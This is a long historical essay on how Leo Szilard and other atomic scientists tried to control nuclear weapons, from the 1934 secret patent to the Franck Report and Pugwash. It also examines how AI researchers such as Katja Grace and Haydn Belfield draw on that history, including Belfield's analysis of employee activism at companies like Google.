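# Nuclear scientists' activism as a model for AI researchers: Szilard, Pugwash and their uses

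## What the atomic scientists did and why AI researchers cite them

Between 1933 and 1957 a small group of physicists foresaw the atomic bomb, helped to build it, and then tried to limit what governments did with it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power, took part in almost every stage. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history, because the atomic scientists were also experts who expected a dangerous technology before most politicians did and were developing it themselves. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote about Szilard in 2015. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, has drawn on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, to ask how much power AI researchers have. Since October 2023 senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have also met in the International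 Dialogues on AI Safety, which can be compared with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War talked about nuclear weapons.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction.

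If each fission causes exactly two more, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings the newest generation alone contains 2^80 fissions, or about 1.2 × 10^24. That many atoms of uranium-235 weigh roughly half a kilogram. In a bomb, each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain it.

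Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction more than five years before anyone discovered fission. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. Crossing a London street soon afterwards, Szilard realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. His first candidate was beryllium, which cannot do this, because he had relied on an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium. He could already picture the consequences of a chain reaction from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

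### What they tried

The table sorts the main episodes by kind of action.

| Kind of action | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1934: Szilard applies for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigns to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. 1939–1940: Szilard urges physicists not to publish results useful for a bomb. |
| Advice to government | August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter, prepared with Szilard, that alerts President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. 1944: the Danish physicist Niels Bohr appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. Spring 1945: Szilard tries to reach Roosevelt and then Truman. |
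| Resignation and refusal | December 1944: Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. 1957: leading German scientists publicly refuse to work on nuclear weapons. |
| Dissent inside the project | 11 June 1945: the Franck Report. 17 July 1945: Szilard's petition to Truman. |
| Public lobbying | 1945–1946: project scientists organise and campaign for civilian and international control. 1955: the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. |
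| Talks with the other side | 1947: Szilard publishes an open letter to Stalin. 1957: the first Pugwash conference. |

The scientists' dissent came late in the project. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project less than eight months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Szilard's petition is dated the day after the first test explosion.

### Rotblat's resignation

Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, a recent study of the German programme, reports that Germany lost interest in nuclear research after military setbacks in 1942. The Americans learned this only in late 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. James Chadwick, who led the British team at Los Alamos, probably passed the news to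 Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the team. Rotblat told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the news decided the matter for him.

Earlier events had prepared Rotblat to leave the Manhattan Project. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat also had long talks with Bohr about a coming arms race between East and West. He still stayed for most of the year, but asked to leave once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason.

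Rotblat gathered the other scientists' reasons for staying from conversations at the time and long afterwards. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some accepted the argument that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and put the question off until peace. Others thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use the work. This is one man's impression, published forty years later. The bomb was dropped on Hiroshima three weeks after the test, while the war was still going on, so the scientists who put off the question had little or no time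 to influence the decision.

Rotblat's resignation had little chance of persuading anyone, because his colleagues were not told the reason for it. Security officers confronted Chadwick with a file of allegations that Rotblat planned to carry secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the file was largely fabricated, but the chief of intelligence still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story apparently became public only with Rotblat's 1985 essay.

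Historians have since complicated Rotblat's account of leaving the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, reports the case made by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that officials partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home and see their former chief, a Communist. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing anyone who was not British from the team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. For some years after the war, Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) likewise finds papers that do not fit parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's essay allowed, "but no less noble".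 Rotblat's conviction was real, but the episode is weaker evidence than it looks that conviction alone made him leave.

### The Franck Report and the petition

Szilard stayed in the project and tried to reach the president. In March 1945 Einstein wrote Roosevelt a letter introducing Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015) finds no evidence that Roosevelt read the memorandum Szilard had prepared. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it on, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

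In June a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, made the fullest argument from inside the project against a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first argued that the American lead could not last, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union was likely to find uranium on its own territory. A larger stockpile would not provide safety either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Only an international agreement could provide protection, so how the United States first revealed the bomb mattered a great deal.

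The committee considered two possibilities. If international agreement was possible, an attack without warning would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement was not possible, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, so the United States would do better to delay even a demonstration and lengthen its lead. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

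Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, attached a covering note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect if the bomb was not used. Compton also sat with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a panel of scientists that advised the government on the bomb. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Franck's committee had also disclaimed such authority, but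 it held that people who knew of a danger hidden from everyone else had a duty to speak.

Szilard turned next to a petition. The draft of 3 July asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it, and he softened the text in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* to widen support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. It had 69 co-signers, many of them junior chemists and research assistants, though the physicist Eugene Wigner also signed. Other reported totals range from 60 to about 150, partly because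 several drafts circulated in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee.

At Oak Ridge, the military authorities stopped the petition as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. The signed Chicago copy went from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and according to the Nuclear Museum, neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Byrnes had no part in stopping the petition, although it is easy to confuse these events with his refusal of the earlier memorandum.

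The petitioners' doubts were common in Chicago. The Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* describes a poll of the laboratory's scientists in which only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military manner, while 46 percent chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. That wording doesn't specify whether the target could be a city, so the poll cannot show that a majority supported the petition. Signing could hurt a scientist's career. Few signatories went on working in the weapons industry, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the archives, found two later official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates their employment ended. Dannen infers that officials used the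 lists to retaliate.

### After the war

The scientists had more success once the bomb was public. Groups from the project's laboratories merged into the Federation of American Scientists, and in December 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, became editor of the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The scientists first campaigned against the May–Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large share in running atomic energy. After they had lobbied for months, Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

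This changed who ran the programme more than what the programme did. The commission's first leaders repeatedly tried to loosen the secrecy rules, and Wellerstein attributes their failure chiefly to the shocks of 1949 and 1950: the Soviet test, the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb and the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs. By the late 1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons, according to the physicist Zia Mian.

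International control failed. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Szilard later said that by bombing cities America had lost the moral argument it might have used to get rid of the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys scholars who give other reasons: early Cold War tension, unwillingness to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Most of these obstacles would have remained even if Truman had followed the Franck committee's advice and demonstrated the bomb on a barren island, so a demonstration probably would not have been enough to secure international control.

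### What the comparison can be for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, studied how writers on AI use this history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory, and left out those that only mentioned the analogy. She sorted the resulting 43 works by problem: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

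Her main finding is that many uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe where the two cases differ. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that preserves one country's lead. Still others try to widen the range of policies that people will discuss by pointing out that governments in the 1940s seriously considered giving up control of a decisive weapon.

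Critics of the analogy point to large differences. A nuclear weapon is a military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, unlike uranium, which is a scarce physical material. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled the bomb from early on. AI also changes faster, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is, with no event like Hiroshima to settle the question.

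Hatz's reply answers critics who reject every comparison because the technologies differ, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular lesson is sound. The sample consists of works by people who already considered the nuclear case instructive, so it can show how they use the analogy but not whether they are right to use it. Two of the differences critics raise also bear directly on scientists' activism. The atomic scientists had a single government as both employer and audience, while AI researchers mostly work for competing companies. The atomic scientists also won their one clear political victory after Hiroshima had made the danger plain to everyone, whereas AI researchers are arguing about harms that are still largely in the future.

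Only the first of Hatz's four groups covers the years when the scientists themselves tried to steer events, and she observes that more recent work tends to look to later institutions and treaties. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers who study those years, points out that no one can directly observe what would otherwise have happened. Any claim that Szilard made a difference, for better or worse, therefore depends on an estimate of how events would have gone without him.

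## Szilard's early warning: Katja Grace's study and the dispute over the 1939 letter

People who work on the dangers of a technology that does not exist yet have to ask whether such early work has ever helped, and Szilard is the usual example of a case where it did. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of an October 2013 discussion between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Karnofsky expected people to cooperate seriously once they recognised a danger, and he asked for historical cases of dangerous technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, cited Szilard and the letter to Roosevelt, but doubted that a president would act on such a letter today.

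Both men assumed that the letter had worked. Grace's 72-page report for MIRI, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), examined whether Szilard had foreseen a new danger years ahead and usefully acted on it, and whether the case held lessons for AI. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them.

### Six features of early AI safety work

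Critics had suggested that AI safety work has six features that successful efforts to reduce a risk rarely have. *Examples of early action on risks*, from AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, explains that pessimism about AI safety may be justified if people have often made efforts of this kind and failed, but that the lack of successes means little if they have seldom tried.

The table applies the six features to Szilard's three efforts. It uses AI Impacts' scores for the patent and changes them where the situation was different by 1939.

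| Feature | Secret patent, 1934 | Self-censorship campaign, 1939–1940 | Letter to Roosevelt, August 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the problem is unlike earlier ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little concern among leading scientists | Yes, for at least five years | Partly: several prominent physicists shared the worry | Partly, for the same reason |
| Complex prediction | Yes: it depended on an unknown reaction | Partly: physicists now knew of fission | Partly, for the same reason |
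| Narrow solution, of little use if the danger proves unreal | Mostly, though it might have encouraged research | Yes: secrecy mainly slows foreign research | Partly: it encouraged American research |
| Little feedback on whether the effort is working | Yes | Partly: Szilard revised his plan after it failed | Yes |
| Action fifteen or more years ahead | Possibly: the bomb came after eleven years | Unlikely: he feared a bomb in the coming war | Unlikely, for the same reason |

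AI Impacts is more generous to the two later efforts, and thinks it plausible that even the self-censorship campaign began fifteen years before Szilard expected the danger. That is hard to believe, because Szilard wanted to keep results from Hitler on the eve of a war. The patent is therefore the best match for early AI safety work, and it achieved the least. AI has also advanced since 2015, and senior AI scientists now meet to discuss its dangers, so Szilard's position in 1939 may be a closer comparison than his position in 1934.

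### A patent on a reaction nobody had found

Szilard's patent covered the chain reaction he had thought of in 1933, but he still knew of no nuclear process that could sustain one. In Grace's April 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian explains that Szilard was imagining something closer to artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom unstable and the atom then releases another neutron or two. The patent also relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and no experiment supported either idea.

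Patents normally make an idea public, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret. The War Office turned down Szilard's patent. The Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted British officials to fund the research and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Grace found it unclear whether he wanted secrecy or military attention, and concluded he got neither. The Admiralty filed the patent away and funded no project. When news of fission arrived, physicists in several countries thought of a chain reaction without having seen the patent.

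In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he had taken out patents to make money.

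Wellerstein says that people in 1934 and 1935 saw Szilard, "perhaps accurately", as a kind of crank. They had no good reason to think his idea would work, and it looks brilliant today only if one ignores the parts that were wrong. This complicates citing Szilard as proof that experts should heed early warnings, because an official who funded every proposal of similar quality would have funded many failures. Still, the patent work left Szilard better prepared than anyone else when fission was discovered. He had thought about chain reactions for five years and knew at once which measurement to make.

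### Why the number of neutrons mattered

That measurement was of the number of neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more on average. Some neutrons escape, and nuclei absorb others without splitting, so each fission must release more than one. In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University in New York estimated the number at about two, which meant that at least half the neutrons had to cause another fission. As Weart notes, this made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

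Fermi had doubted from the start that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells how Fermi first answered Szilard's worry with "Nuts!" and then put the chance at 10 percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. The supplement suggests that Fermi had no physical argument and that he lost the dispute over publishing. In Weart's account, however, Fermi's doubt about the neutrons was a physical argument, though a mistaken one, and he and Szilard did publish in the spring of 1939.

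Szilard and Teller had urged secrecy in mid-March, just after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but at first he accepted the majority's wish to wait and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the papers. Szilard's group then proposed a system that would protect a scientist's claim to a discovery. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would record the date and delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group promised support. Bohr doubted that the secret would hold but agreed to cooperate.

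The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team had already published that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. Szilard had written to him in February, promising to cable if the Americans decided on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and a letter from Fermi in the meantime did not mention secrecy. When the proposal arrived, it appeared to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French team believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, and needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. They also thought that a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and was many years away. An American news agency had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made their discovery first, which also made secrecy look pointless. Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish.

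His team's estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, published on 22 April, was too high; the true average is about 2.5. The error made a chain reaction look easier than it was, because only 29 percent of the neutrons would need to split another nucleus, rather than 40 percent. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned his government. In Germany one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. According to MIRI's summary, the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart writes more cautiously that governments began to support research into nuclear energy, and that only some of it led towards a bomb.

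### Secrecy after the first failure

MIRI also says the campaign "largely ended" with Joliot-Curie's paper, but the results that would have helped Germany most came a year later, and Szilard helped to keep them out of print. To build a reactor, physicists needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common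 form of uranium, into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

By then Szilard had improved his plan by suggesting extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had no reputation to rely on. The government declined to impose any rules, and in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, unaware that their work had anything to do with fission, published the first step towards plutonium, which drew protests. Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had talked at length with Szilard and Wigner, persuaded journal editors to send him every paper related to fission before publication. Within weeks a committee of physicists controlled which of these papers appeared in America. The fall of France had changed minds, and Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

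Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may have made little difference because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Weart gives the secrecy more weight and thinks that publishing the carbon figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace's cautious verdict fits the evidence better, though the carbon case does show how withholding one number could delay a rival by years. German leaders turned down a full bomb programme in 1942 mainly because it would take too long and use scarce labour and materials, and a better moderator would not have removed those obstacles.

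Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Civilian officials and then the army took over the system. The physicists expected secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent. In 1945, officials stamped Szilard's own petition secret.

### What the letter to Roosevelt achieved

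In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner visited Einstein on Long Island. According to Stoff's *The "Einstein Letter"*, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it now controlled, and Szilard was sure this meant a German bomb project. He first wanted Einstein to write to the Belgian queen mother, because the Belgian Congo had rich deposits of uranium. The letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August, warned that powerful new bombs were conceivable and asked the government to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and help speed up experiments.

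Many accounts treat this letter as the beginning of the American bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, for example, says that it "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Grace accepted that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to the Advisory Committee on Uranium, but found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the work. Wellerstein goes further, pointing out that the committee paid for modest experiments and that by 1941 American officials had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to build in time for the war.

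The change came from Britain, where a group of scientists called the MAUD Committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans believed, though too costly for Britain alone. It sent its report to Washington, where the chairman of the American committee did not pass it on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, went to the United States to find out what had happened and helped to convince the Americans, most importantly Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. Bush took fission research away from the American committee and, late in 1942, pushed the project into production. He expected the bomb to cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

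Wellerstein doubts that the letter Szilard arranged changed when the bomb was built. *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission and that another part of the government might have set up a similar committee. It suggests that the story lasted partly because the government included the letter in its official history of the project after Hiroshima, since the public could hardly object to a bomb that a famous pacifist had thought necessary. In the interview, Wellerstein admits that his interpretation is stronger than most historians' and that the committee may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. But Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941, more than two years after the letter and just after the British report arrived, which supports Wellerstein's view.

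### Belfield's case against the race

Grace asked whether Szilard had reduced a danger, but Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that Szilard and his colleagues increased one. They believed they were racing Hitler, so they called for and joined a crash programme whose spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP. But Germany decided against such a programme in June 1942, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious one during the war. On this view, the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Without their push, the United States would have found the expense harder to justify in peacetime, and Soviet spies would have had less to steal. Belfield adds that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin died in March 1953.

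His second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, believed the Soviet Union was about to gain a huge lead in intercontinental missiles. Official estimates predicted several hundred Soviet missiles as early as 1959, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans about forty. Belfield thinks this fear brought the missile build-up forward by around five years. He concludes that AI researchers should check that a race exists, be careful when someone demands secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily.

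### Whether Wellerstein and Belfield can both be right

Belfield calls the letter a tragedy, while Wellerstein thinks it changed almost nothing. These views need not conflict, because Belfield's argument does not have to depend on the letter. In a reply to readers, he said that little happened in America from 1939 until 1941, when an Australian scientist, evidently Oliphant, persuaded his American colleagues. The British report was also the work of scientists, and drew on a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235. Scientists as a group could therefore have been essential even though Szilard's letter was not.

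This version of Belfield's argument is easier to defend, but it offers less guidance to an individual. If Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have made the case. Joliot-Curie's paper had helped to start the British research, so the failure of Szilard's secrecy campaign in 1939 may be one reason America got the bomb when it did.

The British report also weakens the claim that the sprint rested on a mistake, because its central finding, that a bomb was feasible, was true. A country on the brink of a world war might have wanted such a weapon even without a German rival, and the United States went on to use it against Japan. Belfield replies that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all judged a bomb too expensive and too slow, so restraint was the normal choice. But none of them was as rich as the United States, and the British declined partly because they thought the Americans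 could do it. Belfield's reasons make some delay plausible, but the figure of ten years is a guess with no calculation behind it.

### Hindsight and selected cases

Several readers objected that Belfield was judging the scientists by what they learned later. One argued that when a murderous regime might get the bomb first, people should weigh how bad that would be, not simply doubt the threat. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, but answered that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been very valuable, and that neither build-up stopped once the truth came out, in 1944 and 1961. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a version of the argument published that July in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes further, calling the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942.

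Belfield's first lesson was nearly impossible to follow during the war. One reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* notes that the Americans could not be confident about the German programme until after an invasion, and by then most of the work was under way. The second half of Belfield's answer is stronger because it concerns what people did once they had the information. Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed.

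Another reader complained that both main cases point the same way. Belfield had mentioned opposite errors only in passing, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, when they needed four years. Belfield replied that he wanted to give machine learning researchers a memorable example, so that they would stop and check before backing a sprint, and had never meant to show which error is more common. He suspects that overestimates are more common, since armed forces and their suppliers gain from alarming figures. He adds the example of the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when the United States built more than 2,500 bombers against a Soviet force that never came close to that size. But he calls the question open. His cases justify checking whether a rival is racing, but not assuming that it isn't.

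### What would count as an AI sprint

Belfield feared that people who worry about AI would one day decide that a rival, most likely China, had more than a 10 percent chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They would then call for a sprint, which he put at 0.4 percent of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year. American GDP is now above $30 trillion, so the same share would be somewhat more than $120 billion. AI spending is well above even that. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* put it at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in March 2025, and it has kept growing in 2026.

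The two sums are not quite comparable, because Aguirre's covers many companies and much of it pays for products and for the computers that serve customers, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single government programme with one aim. The comparison still shows that Belfield's threshold no longer distinguishes a sprint from ordinary business. Companies passed it in pursuit of profit, without anyone like Einstein having to persuade a president, and they really are competing with one another.

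Belfield suggested ways to investigate whether a rival government is rushing to develop AI, such as tracking large computing sites and noticing when leading researchers stop publishing. The Bulletin article warns that the answers may be unreliable, because a country can fake software progress more easily than it can fake a missile.

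## Researchers as employees: Haydn Belfield's account of their power

Belfield's advice that AI researchers should not give up their power too easily assumes that they have power. Two years before he wrote about races, he tried to explain in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) where that power came from and whether it would last. The paper is mainly about what AI researchers did between 2013 and 2019. Belfield mentions nuclear scientists only briefly, listing nuclear physicists among earlier groups of experts who influenced policy and noting the part that weapons scientists played in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

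### Campaigns from 2013 to 2019

Belfield uses "AI community" to mean researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, mostly at companies and universities in the United States and Europe. One of this community's causes was a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets on their own. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and late that year governments agreed to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By the time Belfield wrote, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter of July 2015. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons.

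Google's employees won the best-known victory. In March 2018 they learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, 3,000 of them signed a letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The next month 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, and the walkout helped to end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

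Other campaigns achieved less. Employee letters at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce opposing work for immigration and border agencies had no clear result. Two Google employees circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

It is hard to say how much of this the protests caused. Google said it left the JEDI contest because the work might conflict with its principles and because it lacked government certifications that parts of the work required. Maven is better evidence of their effect, because Google already had the contract and chose not to continue it.

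### When experts persuade governments

Belfield's first explanation treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He takes five conditions for such a network's success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

1. The issue is uncertain and prominent, so politicians want advice.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand how they think.
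3. The field has "policy field coherence", which means that it involves technical systems, that respected figures exist, and that the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts act early, or on details that politicians leave to specialists.
5. They have credibility and are more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI researchers met all five conditions in 2020, with some weak spots. Nobody had figures on the harm autonomous weapons did to people, because armies had not yet deployed them. He also expected researchers to find it harder to have influence as the terms of debate settled and the subject became more political. His test is loose, because he judges each condition by description and does not compare AI researchers with a group of experts who failed.

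### When employees win against managers

The second explanation starts from the fact that nearly all AI researchers work for someone else. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond to an organisation they object to. They can argue for change, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Voice has more influence when managers believe that exit may follow. How much managers concede depends on each side's bargaining power, meaning its ability to impose losses on the other if they reach no agreement and to withstand its own. The table lists five influences on bargaining power, which Belfield takes from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis.

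| Influence | Belfield's view in 2020 | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Favours researchers: services need constant upkeep, and companies like Google depend on public goodwill | Little change |
| Structure of bargaining | Favours employers: unions are rare, and non-disclosure agreements bind people even after they leave | Little change, unless politicians strengthened unions |
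| Way of working | Favours researchers: a company cannot carry on with a skeleton crew | Weaker if companies moved from research to routine application |
| Economic conditions | Favours researchers: demand for them exceeds supply | Uncertain: both supply and demand were growing |
| Commitment to collective action | Favours researchers: several had resigned publicly | Uncertain: newcomers might not share the same culture |

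The main evidence that AI specialists were scarce was their pay. Those with little or no experience in industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so nobody knew how scarce they were. On willingness to leave, Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. He ended by asking whether talent would stay scarce and whether researchers would stay united.

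### Government, managers and staff

In an appendix, Belfield uses the political scientist George Tsebelis's idea of a veto player, anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. In 2020 few leading American AI organisations did research on autonomous weapons. For that to change, the government had to want the work, managers had to accept it and employees had to do it, so each of the three could block it. Belfield suspects that governments and managers thought they were the only veto players until employees objected.

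Tsebelis holds that change is less likely when there are many veto players, when they want different things, and when each is internally united. Belfield found only three veto players, but their aims differed widely and the employees were fairly united.

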